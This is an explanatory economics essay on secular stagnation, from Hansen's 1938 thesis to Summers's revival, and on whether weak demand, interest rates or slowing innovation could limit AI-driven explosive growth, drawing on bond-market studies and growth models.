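# Secular stagnation and the case against AI-driven explosive growth

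## What is secular stagnation, and why did Hansen and Summers expect it?

Secular stagnation is a long-lasting shortage of demand in a rich economy. ("Secular" here means "long-term".) People want to save more than anyone wants to invest, at every interest rate the economy can reach, so workers and factories stand idle for years, much longer than in an ordinary recession. The American economist Alvin Hansen set out the thesis in 1938, late in the Great Depression. It fell out of favour during the boom after the Second World War, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived it in 2013.

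The phrase now also appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people expect AI to cause explosive growth, meaning that the whole economy would grow about ten times faster than the recent norm. Most writers put the threshold at 30% a year. Doubters use decades of disappointing growth as their reference class, the set of past cases from which they draw a prior (the probability they give to explosive growth before weighing the specific evidence for it). How good this inference is depends heavily on why growth was slow.

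### Two claims under one name

Hansen and Summers claimed that demand was too weak to use everything the economy could produce. Many writers also use "secular stagnation" for a different claim, that the amount the economy can produce has grown slowly. Buiter (2023), in *Secular stagnation not secular stagflation*, for instance, uses the term to mean just sustained slower growth. The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen hold a version of the second claim and blame slower innovation. Their view is better called supply-side stagnation. The evidence for it comes mostly from labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth in output left over after counting growth in labour and capital. TFP is the usual proxy for innovation.

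An economy can have weak demand without slow technical progress, as the American economy did in Hansen's day. Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016), in *Secular stagnation*, a history of the idea, cite Gordon's figures for American productivity, which grew 3.8% a year from 1937 to 1940, against 0.8% a year from 2009 to 2014. The economy Hansen was describing therefore had mass unemployment together with very fast technical progress. Alan Sweezy, an economist in Hansen's circle, argued in 1943 that stagnation meant idle capacity caused by excess saving and did not imply a halt to invention. But weak demand and slow technical progress can also reinforce each other, since firms that expect slow growth have less reason to invest. Low GDP growth alone is not enough to establish which of the two is at work.

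### Hansen's argument in 1938

In 1937 the American recovery from the Depression gave way to a second, very steep slump. Hansen's *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), the printed text of his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, tries to explain why recoveries had become so feeble. It starts from an argument that Hansen thought every school of economists accepted. An economy at full employment earns more than it consumes. Unless the government acts to raise consumption, investment in things like new houses, machines and railways has to absorb the difference. If investment falls short, firms cannot sell all that a fully employed workforce would make, so they make less and lay people off.

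Hansen doubted that cheap credit could fill the gap. On this view, firms invest because they expect a profit from new markets or new methods, and a low interest rate does little to make a firm invest if it expects neither.

Hansen said profitable investment had come from three sources: population growth, the opening of new territory and resources, and invention. They matter because investment depends much more on how fast output is growing than on how high it is. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its output (the figure is only for illustration). If output grows at 4% a year, keeping capital in proportion takes net investment of 12% of output each year. If growth drops to 1.5%, it takes only 4.5%, so investment falls by more than half even though income has not fallen. Those growth rates are roughly Hansen's own for the United States before the First World War, 4% for total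 output and 1.5% for output per head.

Hansen called investment "widening" when capital only keeps pace with output, and "deepening" when the capital needed for each unit of output rises. He concluded from the available statistics for England and the United States that investment over the previous fifty years had been mainly widening, which is why the slowdown in population growth looked so serious.

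People remember Hansen's address for its estimates of how much population growth had contributed to capital formation. Output per head had risen by about 1.5% a year on both sides of the Atlantic, while total output had risen by roughly 3% in western Europe and nearly 4% in the United States. Population growth accounted for the difference. If capital grew in step with output, population growth must have accounted for a similar share of capital formation, which Hansen put at about 40% in western Europe and about 60% in the United States for the last half of the nineteenth century. The arithmetic is loose (1.5 out of 3 leaves half, not 40%), and Hansen offered it as a first approximation. But the argument does not need much precision, because American population growth was slowing so sharply. The population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s and was growing by half that amount in the 1930s,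 and the best forecasts put growth in the 1940s at a third of the 1920s figure.

The contribution of new territory was harder to measure because settlers and capital had moved west together. Hansen guessed that new territory and population growth combined had accounted for about half of all new capital in the nineteenth century. By 1914 about a quarter of England's accumulated capital was abroad. By the time Hansen wrote, little land remained to settle, and he did not expect Russia, India or China to take foreign capital on the old scale.

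With the other two outlets closing, faster technical progress was the one private remedy still available. Hansen thought no error was greater than treating technology as a major cause of unemployment, and wrote that the times called for "not a slowing down in the progress of science and technology" but an acceleration.

The progress had to be of a kind that absorbed enormous amounts of capital, as the railway and the car did, the car partly through the roads it required. Inventions that save capital worsen the shortage of investment outlets. Great industries also arrive at irregular intervals. Once one stops growing, the investment it prompted dries up even if the industry keeps producing as much as before, and Hansen saw no industry of comparable size emerging in the 1930s. Monopoly reduced investment further, since a firm without serious competitors can put off buying a new machine until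 the old one has paid for itself.

Hansen was cautious about relying on public spending. In the address, he estimated that full employment required a national income of about $80 billion. He thought the government should spend heavily to keep income from falling below about $60 billion, but taper its spending as income neared $70 billion, because bottlenecks and rising costs would by then offset much of the benefit.

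### What happened to the forecast

The population forecast failed, because Hansen did not foresee the baby boom. Singh (2024), in *Larry Summers isn't worried about secular stagnation anymore*, treats this as a failure of the forecast and not of the theory, and notes that real interest rates and population growth have tended to move together since. The economy boomed too. Paul Samuelson and Everett Hagen had warned in 1943 that a return to normal was impossible once military spending stopped, but there was no second Depression. (Hansen, to be fair, had by then come to think a fairly long post-war boom possible.)

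George Terborgh made a more pointed attack in 1945, in a book published by a federation of equipment makers' associations. In Backhouse and Boianovsky's summary, Terborgh argued that population growth had begun to slow and the frontier had closed by the end of the nineteenth century, yet no depression had followed. He also argued that slower population growth changes the age structure in ways that reduce saving as well as investment. Hansen replied that under his thesis stagnation had always been avoidable, but only with the right policy. He later credited the post-war boom to the "massive fiscal powers of the federal government".

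This defence is partly fair, because a forecast that rests on falling population growth has not been tested if population growth recovers. But a theory that attributes every slump to a lack of investment outlets and every boom to the government is very hard to disprove. Terborgh's point about timing is the better test of the two. Hansen's account fits the timing only if cars and electricity filled the gap until 1929, which makes technology the main part of the explanation.

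The idea also disappeared because economic theory changed. By the 1970s most macroeconomists used models of a single household that plans over an infinite future. In such a model the long-run real interest rate cannot fall below the rate at which the household discounts the future, which must be positive. The models therefore ruled out chronic excess saving by assumption.

### Summers and the lower bound

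Summers (2013), in *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer*, started from two puzzles. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the United States had easy money, reckless lending and inflated house prices, but no great boom: inflation was low and factories were under no strain. After the crisis, the panic was over by late 2009, but four years later the share of adults in work had not risen at all and GDP had fallen further behind its potential. Summers compared the crisis to a power failure, because one would expect the economy to catch up quickly once it ended, but this did not happen.

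A fall in the natural rate of interest to minus 2% or minus 3% in the middle of the 2000s would explain both. The natural rate, written r*, is the real interest rate at which desired saving equals desired investment at full employment. A real rate is the stated (nominal) rate minus expected inflation. Normally a central bank can steer the actual rate down to r*, but it cannot push its nominal rate much below zero, a limit called the lower bound. NHPR's *Where Are Interest Rates Going?* (2023) explains that people would keep their money in cash rather than pay a bank a lot to hold it.

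Suppose desired saving is 20 + r and desired investment is 24 − r, both as percentages of full-employment GDP, where r is the real interest rate in percent. They are equal when r is 2, so r* = 2, and the economy saves and invests 22% of GDP. If investment opportunities then shrink and desired investment falls to 16 − r, the two are equal only when r is −2. If the central bank can lower the real rate to −2%, saving and investment settle at 18% of GDP and nobody need lose a job. But if expected inflation is 1% and the nominal rate cannot go below zero, the real rate cannot go below −1%.

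| | Real rate (%) | Desired saving (% of GDP) | Desired investment (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in investment | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| After it, if the rate can fall freely | −2 | 18 | 18 |
| After it, with the rate at its floor | −1 | 19 | 17 |

In the last row, desired saving exceeds desired investment by 2% of GDP. Actual saving has to equal actual investment, so firms cut output and household income falls until households want to save less. If they save 40 cents less for every dollar of lost income (again an invented figure), output has to fall by 5% to bring saving down from 19 to 17. Output then stays down, because nothing in the example pushes it back up. Expected inflation of 2% would prevent this by letting the real rate reach −2%. Government borrowing of 2% of GDP would also work, by absorbing the surplus saving, as would Hansen's remedy, new investment opportunities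 of the same size.

A. C. Pigou, a critic of Hansen's theory, read a negative natural rate into it in 1943, and Lawrence Klein then adopted the idea. Hansen himself had not argued in those terms. Summers mainly added the claim that the lower bound could be a chronic problem. He also updated the list of causes, pointing in papers from 2014 to 2016 to slower population growth, inequality (the rich save more), cheaper capital goods, and information industries that need little capital.

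The idea soon became respectable. In a speech on the Federal Reserve's website, Stanley Fischer (2017) gave the risk of getting stuck at the lower bound as the first reason for policymakers to worry about low rates. Rachel and Summers (2019), in *On Secular Stagnation in the Industrialized World*, judged the rich countries "highly prone to secular stagnation" for the foreseeable future and argued that only extraordinary government deficits had kept real rates from falling far lower. Rogoff (2024) complained that economists and central banks had largely come to treat the thesis as dogma.

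They might have taken an old objection more seriously. Henry Simons and others argued in Hansen's time that demand for durable assets rises steeply as interest rates approach zero, because a very cheap loan makes almost any long-lived project worth building. If so, investment would revive before r* fell far below zero. The example above excludes this possibility by assuming that investment responds as weakly at low rates as at high ones.

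### The test since 2021

As late as March 2020, Summers expected slow growth, low inflation and low interest rates to continue. Then the US government spent about $5 trillion on pandemic stimulus, inflation surged, and by April 2024 the Federal Reserve's policy rate stood at 5.33%. According to NHPR, Summers and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, agree that the spending ended the shortage of demand and then raised demand too far. This seems to fit Hansen's warning about bottlenecks. The episode supports the mechanism, since a large enough increase in demand did lift the economy out of stagnation, but it counts against the forecast that low rates would last.

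Summers changed position early in 2023, guessing that the era of secular stagnation would not return. In a debate that March, reported in Bloomberg News' *Summers, Blanchard Spar Over Long-Run Level of Interest Rates* (2023), Summers suggested a real neutral rate (treated here as r*) of 1.5% to 2%, while the Federal Reserve's projections implied about 0.5%. A year later Summers told Singh that secular stagnation was "not the right paradigm now", and around the same time put the nominal neutral rate at probably over 4%, or a little over 2% in real terms if inflation is at its 2% target. The reasons were retiring baby boomers spending their savings, public debt, defence, and heavy investment in green energy, supply chains and, prospectively, AI. Summers denied any contradiction, arguing that economic theories fit particular periods and that the period had changed.

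Blanchard disagreed. Real rates on government bonds had been falling steadily worldwide since the 1980s, and neither the pandemic nor inflation had removed the causes. He expected older populations and higher incomes to keep producing saving, so he called the higher rates "an interlude". The Irish Times' *The future of interest rates is a riddle* (2023) placed the IMF close to this view, and Obstfeld, in a later survey, also allows that low rates may keep returning. But both men thought a return to the near-zero rates of the 2010s unlikely, so they disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

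Rachel (2025), a former co-author of Summers, makes the fullest attempt to settle the question with numbers. _What Next for r*?_ models the supply of and demand for capital across the advanced economies. In the model, r* falls from about 5% in 1970 to 0.6% in 2025, with a plausible range of 0 to 1.2%, and then drifts down towards zero by 2050. Slower productivity growth, longer retirements and slower population growth explain much of the fall, while rising government debt pushes r* up. In a comment printed with the paper, Adrien Auclert concludes that it "refutes" Summers's idea of a new normal of higher rates.

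Rachel's central estimate does not refute Summers, because by design it includes only the forces that economists were discussing before the pandemic and so leaves out most of what Summers says has changed. When Rachel adds newer forces one at a time, two of the six scenarios (a lasting fear of inflation, and an AI boom) each raise r* by about one percentage point. Either would put it close to the 1.5% to 2% that Summers suggested. Returning r* to 3% or more takes several of these forces at once. Auclert's comment also gives reasons to think the central estimate is too low. In that estimate, government debt rises only from 82% to 90% of GDP by 2050, and the simplified life cycle includes savers over 120 years old with enormous fortunes, which probably exaggerates how much rising life expectancy adds to saving.

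A second comment, by Marco Del Negro, estimates r* from inflation and bond yields, without modeling why people save. It puts r* in 2024 at 0.31% for the advanced economies together and 0.46% for the United States. That is close to Rachel's level, but it follows a rise since 2019 of about 0.8 percentage points for the group and 1.1 for the United States. These estimates favor Blanchard's view of the level, but they also support Summers's view that r* has moved. The 95% range for 2024 is wide, from about −1.5% to above 2%.

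With inflation at 2%, the real rate can fall to about −2%, so secular stagnation in the strict sense, a permanent shortage of demand, requires an r* below that. Del Negro's estimates imply an r* of roughly −0.5% in 2019, well above the −2% or −3% that Summers supposed in 2013. The two aren't fully comparable, because Del Negro estimates a long-run trend and Summers was talking about the rate needed in a depressed economy a few years after a crash. Even so, the estimates suggest that the rich world went through a long spell of weak demand in the 2010s, with rates close to the floor, and perhaps never the permanent shortage in the example.

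Low interest rates can cause trouble even when they are above the floor. The Federal Reserve cuts its rate by about five percentage points in an average recession. If r* is 0.6% and inflation is 2%, it would start from 2.6% and could make only about half that cut before reaching the floor. If r* is 1.5% to 2%, as Summers suggested in 2023, it would start from 3.5% to 4%, which is still too low for a five-point cut.

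## Could weak demand limit growth from AI?

Building AI data centres absorbs savings, which raises r*. But automation may lower r* by moving income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital, who save more of it. If the second effect is much larger, rich countries could face the permanent shortage of demand that Summers feared in 2013, even during a technological boom.

### Data centres as an outlet for savings

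AI is a good candidate for the large, capital-absorbing industry that Hansen could not find in the 1930s. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that capital spending by the five firms leading the AI build-out was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate that US spending on data centres and factories for IT equipment has risen to 0.8% of GDP. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* cites estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025.

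AI firms get some of the money from other people's savings. They sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Higher share prices also encourage shareholders to spend more and save less, which raises r* further.

Hansen warned that when a major industry stops growing, the investment it prompts disappears. The BIS raises a similar concern by comparing the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom, all of which ended with a fall in investment and a recession. Chips become obsolete much faster than canals, so AI firms would have to keep spending heavily to replace them, but this would not make spending grow.

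### How much extra saving would it take?

The table adds AI to the example from the previous section, which started with desired saving of 20 + r and desired investment of 24 − r, both in percent of full-employment GDP. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Desired saving | Desired investment | r* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 + r | 24 − r | 2 |
| AI adds 3 to investment | 20 + r | 27 − r | 3.5 |
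| AI adds 3 to investment and 5 to saving | 25 + r | 27 − r | 1 |
| AI adds 3 to investment and 9 to saving | 29 + r | 27 − r | −1 |
| The investment boom ends, but saving stays 9 higher | 29 + r | 24 − r | −2.5 |

In this example, r* falls by half a percentage point for every 1% of GDP by which the extra saving exceeds the extra investment. With inflation at 2%, the floor for real rates is about −2%. An r* of −1% is therefore awkward but manageable, while an r* of −2.5% is lower than real rates can go. At a real rate of −2%, people would want to save 27% of GDP and firms would want to invest only 26%, so output would have to fall.

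Suppose workers save 10 cents of an extra dollar and owners save 80 cents. Moving 1% of GDP from workers to owners then adds 0.7% of GDP to saving. To raise saving by 5% of GDP, labour's share of income would have to fall by about 7 percentage points. To raise it by 9% of GDP, the share would have to fall by about 13 points, such as from 60% to 47%. That is a huge change, but it is small compared with what people have in mind when they expect AI to do nearly all the work.

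Automation might also reduce saving. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026) describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save and old people live off their savings. Automation lowers wages, so the young save less and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% at first but ends up 4.2% below its starting level, with 65% less capital. The decline comes from too little saving, the opposite of the problem in secular stagnation. When the young save a larger share of their wages, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

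### Can the economy shrink while technology improves?

Imas begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only ten of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so only the owners can buy food. Together they buy 100 fish and 100 coconuts a day, however many more the machines could supply.

In a numerical example, workers get 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, so average spending per extra dollar is 62 cents. People also spend 38 regardless of their income. GDP settles where spending equals income, at 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%. Average spending per extra dollar drops to 23.5 cents, and spending that does not depend on income rises only to 40, because people already have enough of most things. GDP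 falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

This version has no investment, so whatever the owners save is not spent on anything. When Imas adds investment, the result depends on how far interest rates can fall. Keeping output at 100 would require investment of more than half of output, up from 15% before AI. If rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment to that level, output drops to about 37.

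Imas does not expect this collapse, which would require almost complete automation, owners who can think of nothing new to buy, and governments that do not intervene. People have so far kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games. Imas does think weak demand will push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, but this is a judgement, and the model does not estimate the size of the effect.

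### What central banks and governments could do

A much smaller amount of automation can cause a slump if policy does not respond. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), workers spend everything they earn, and owners of capital save partly because they like being rich. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. With full employment, this would eventually make output 10% higher.

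Suppose output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. Workers spend everything they earn, so the owners' income has to equal the owners' own spending plus investment. In the model, automation changes neither of these at a fixed interest rate, so the owners still earn 40. But automation raises their share of output from 40% to 43%, so output must fall to about 93, and the workers' income falls to 53. Each firm still automates to cut its own costs, without taking into account the customers that other firms lose as a result.

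If the central bank instead sets the interest rate that keeps everyone employed, there is a boom rather than a slump. This rate, r*, rises at first because firms invest heavily in automation, and later falls below where it started because workers receive a smaller share of income. Workers consume less in the early years but eventually more than before.

Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to this policy. In the early years, full employment requires lower real wages, and since money wages adjust slowly, the central bank has to accept some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, r* may fall below the lower bound, though this result depends on the numbers they chose. In their simulation, the real rate on safe bonds starts at about 0.5%, close to Rachel's estimate of r* today, but cannot go below zero. With 2% inflation, a central bank could lower the real rate about two points further.

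Governments can also support demand. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies funded by a tax on owners, which would raise workers' incomes and restrain prices by making labour cheaper. Imas prefers a national investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does, so that income from capital reaches people who spend it. The American stimulus during the pandemic suggests that a rich government can end a shortage of demand quickly if it chooses to. Such a stimulus would carry less risk of inflation in an economy whose capacity was growing fast. Whether the owners of most of the wealth would allow redistribution on the scale required is a political question outside the scope of these models.

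Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump. They study a one-off gain of 10%, far from explosive growth, and note that a lasting rise in the growth rate might increase demand, because firms would invest and owners would spend in anticipation.

### Would firms stop automating?

In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a BIS working paper from October, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) considers how weak demand could stop explosive growth. Very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, leaving innovators a smaller consumer market to sell to. In the version in the BIS's annual report, firms automate another task only if they expect the profits to cover the cost. Firms lose a customer with each worker they displace, so at some point the next task is not worth automating, and productivity stalls even though the technology could automate more.

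The BIS simulation has four possible outcomes. If labour remains essential, output keeps growing at its historical trend of 2% a year. A limited productivity gain raises the growth rate by a constant amount. If AI improves itself, growth accelerates and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the fourth case, the demand bottleneck, growth and r* both rise for a while, then fall below their pre-AI levels.

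The outcome depends on how many tasks AI can automate and how much innovation depends on consumer demand. The modeller chooses both, so the simulation shows that a bottleneck is possible, not that it is likely. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), by contrast, find in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms automate too much because each ignores the demand it destroys for its rivals, and that more productive AI makes the problem worse. Demand falls in their model, but firms still have no reason to hold back the technology.

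AI profits also probably don't depend so heavily on households. Firms buy AI too, and they can use it to make chips, power stations and robots that other firms buy. Korinek, an economist who studies AI and growth, pictures a "human economy" and an "AI economy" evolving in parallel. GDP includes investment, so it can keep growing for a long time while households consume a shrinking share of it. Somebody must want the final product, but that could be the owners, or a government with ambitions in defence or science.

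Hansen's arithmetic gives another reason to doubt that weak demand would limit explosive growth. If capital is worth three years of output, as in the earlier illustration, growth of 2% a year requires net investment of 6% of output, and growth of 30% requires 90%. No economy could invest that much, so explosive growth would require capital to become far cheaper relative to what it produces. But even if capital were worth only one year of output, growth of 30% would still require net investment of 30% of output. An economy growing that fast is much more likely to run short of savings than of investment opportunities. Weak demand is a more serious threat before explosive growth begins, when firms may not invest because they cannot see who would buy what they produce.

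### What bond markets suggest

If investors were confident that explosive growth was coming soon, long-term real interest rates should already be high. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer more to attract lenders. In a simple version of the standard theory,

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + p

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The last term, p, is the yearly chance of an event that would make savings worthless, such as human extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and p is zero, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

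Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that both hopes and fears about AI should raise interest rates. In the blog post that became the paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Klein used the experience of the 1990s to argue in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (August 2026) that real rates were lower than a sustained productivity boom would imply.

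Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors do not regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they rule out a moderate chance of it. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond matures, people will be either dead or so rich that the payment is worth nothing to them. The bond should lose 10% of its price, which adds about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. Even a 50% chance would add only about 2.3 points.

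Uncertainty also holds interest rates down, because people who are unsure about their future income want safe assets. Wachter and Wachter infer from AI firms' spending plans that long-term growth should average about 7% a year, with high risk. Yet in their model the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that "economic growth" covers more than one thing, so its link to interest rates is looser than the formula suggests.

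In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI closer, and yields changed little around the other 13.

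The statistical evidence is only moderately strong. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. With 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result passes the usual 5% threshold on one test and only a 10% threshold on another. With 30 days on each side, it passes neither.

The fall in yields is also the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about growth. In the first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had become less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. Under the later version's assumptions, if growth expectations explained all of the fall in yields, the average release would have cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty such cuts would total about 1.5 points,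 which is hard to believe when investors were paying ever more for AI shares.

Other explanations do not require investors to have become gloomier about growth. Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argues that faster growth makes US government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy much more than spending does. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. This explains less directly why corporate bond yields also fell, as the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study found.

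Ricardo Caballero has proposed an explanation closer to secular stagnation, in which the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of them and so bid up the price of safe bonds. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a pattern that may fit this explanation: yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Closed models plausibly concentrate the profits among fewer people, though the difference could have other causes. If Caballero is right, investors could expect AI to speed up economic growth and still accept lower interest rates.

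## Did innovation slow down, and is it still slow?

Gordon and Cowen blame slow growth on a shortage of important new inventions. AI could end this kind of stagnation more easily than any other kind, because AI may itself be such an invention. But American productivity growth picked up in the 2020s, before AI could have contributed much, so part of the problem may already be gone.

### Gordon: inventions that can happen only once

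Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) and *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) argue that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity, running water and the petrol engine, had transformed ordinary life by about 1970 in ways that can happen only once. A North Carolina farm wife in the 1880s walked about 148 miles a year carrying water. Plumbing eliminated that walk, a gain that no later invention can repeat. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet by 1958, and airliners fly no faster today.

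Computers did less, in Gordon's view. They took over much clerical drudgery from the 1960s onwards, and the internet then brought a burst of fast growth that lasted only eight years. The 2012 paper divides the American record roughly like this:

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3 |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4 |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3 |

Output per hour ends up about twice as high after 81 years of growth at 2.3% a year as it does at 1.4%. By the same comparison, the internet burst added only about 9%. The 2016 book finds a similar pattern in TFP, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014.

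Gordon also describes several "headwinds" that hold back ordinary incomes regardless of innovation. In 2012, Gordon forecast that the disposable income of the bottom 99% of Americans would grow by 0.2% a year for perhaps 25 to 40 years, against 2.0% in the century before 2007. Gordon's restated forecast starts with productivity growth of 1.3% a year, which is low partly because Americans had stopped adding many years of schooling. Ageing and lower participation in work reduce hours per person, lowering growth in output per person to 0.9%. Rising inequality subtracts another 0.5 percentage points for the bottom 99%, and the higher taxes or lower benefits needed to contain public debt subtract 0.2 more, leaving 0.2%.

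The 0.2% figure is a poor guide to how fast Gordon expected the economy to grow, because inequality and debt account for 0.7 percentage points of the decline he projected, and neither limits what the economy can produce. His forecast did not depend on innovation slowing further, since in his account it had already slowed in the 1970s.

The fact that running water can be invented only once doesn't rule out future inventions that are just as important. Gordon answered that people can foresee the course of technology decades ahead, and that the prospects looked modest. Hansen had made a similar judgement in the 1930s. Gordon's restatement reviewed medical research, small robots, 3-D printing, big data, driverless vehicles and fracking, none of which closely resembles today's language models.

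### Cowen: a plateau, not an end

Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) makes a broader argument with a more hopeful ending. It attributes America's fast growth to easy gains that the country had mostly used up by the 1970s. Settlers had taken the free land, engineers had done most of what they could by combining machines with fossil fuels, and schools had enrolled most of the people who would easily benefit.

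The figures on schooling support this well. In *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), an essay for the think tank Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong cites data showing that American workers' average schooling rose from 9.0 years in 1940 to 12.5 in 1980, but only to 13.5 by 2005. More schooling had contributed about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth in output per person. A country can keep getting that growth only if its people keep spending more years in school.

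Cowen did not expect the stagnation to be permanent. The book describes growth as a series of "periodic technological plateaus", with America "waiting for the next major growth revolution". An AI-driven boom would count against Gordon's forecast but fit Cowen's thesis. The thesis is compatible with both slow growth and a sudden end to it, which is a weakness as well as a strength.

DeLong was not persuaded that innovation had slowed meaningfully. Many of the symptoms Cowen listed, such as high unemployment and stagnant median wages, came from a deep recession or an unequal division of income, so they are weak evidence of how quickly technology was improving.

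### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best evidence that progress has become harder. It compares the growth of useful results with the research effort behind it. Effort is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

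Computer chips are a clear example of research becoming less productive. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year.

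The pattern is similar for the American economy as a whole, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has roughly halved. Bloom and colleagues also found falling returns to research in farming and medicine, so the result isn't peculiar to chips. The size of the fall for chips is less certain, because some chip research goes into improvements other than density, such as lower power use.

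This claim differs from Gordon's. Chips kept improving very fast, so the finding is about how much effort progress takes, not how fast or important it is. Growth slows when the supply of researchers stops rising fast enough to offset the greater difficulty of making progress, and AI that can do research might add to that supply.

### Was the slowdown real, and was innovation to blame?

Official statistics miss a lot of the benefits of free maps, search engines and video calls, but the productivity slowdown is very large. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) report that American productivity grew by over 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005 and at half that rate afterwards. After fourteen years at the slower rate, output per hour in 2019 was about a fifth lower than it would have been at the faster rate. For mismeasurement to explain that gap, statisticians would have to be missing output on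 the same scale, and missing much more than they did when electric light and refrigerators were new.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested the idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, but no more in those that used digital technology most heavily. This is hard to explain if uncounted digital services are the main cause. Cowen suspects that the statistics instead overstate growth, because they count spending on finance, health care and education at cost even when it achieves little. DeLong calculates that if waste in those three industries grew by 15% of GDP over 30 years, official figures overstated growth by about half a percentage point a year.

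Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, working with Daniel Rock and Syverson, proposed that new technology does bring benefits, but with a delay. A general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, requires firms to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Accountants record the cost of these changes but do not count the result as output. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the business around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm has built something valuable. If all 100 workers then return to production and make 105 units, measured productivity rises by 17%, although the firm produces only 5% more than it did at the start. This fall and later rise give the theory its name, the productivity J-curve.

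*Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026, Economic Innovation Group) explains that the dip can last well over a decade. This makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can treat disappointing figures as a sign of hidden investment. The theory can also count against optimists, because if firms are now collecting the rewards of earlier investment, official figures exaggerate how fast productivity is improving.

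Servaas Storm, in *The New Normal* (2017), blames weak demand for the slowdown in innovation. Firms that can hire cheaply and don't expect to sell more have little reason to buy labour-saving machines. Workers who lose jobs in advanced industries take low-paid service jobs, which lowers average productivity.

Storm's argument fits the American experience since 2021, when demand recovered strongly and productivity growth then rose. It fits the original slowdown less well, because that began around 2005, before the financial crisis. American productivity also grew very fast in the late 1930s despite mass unemployment. Weak demand probably prolonged the slowdown, but it is a less convincing explanation of how the slowdown started.

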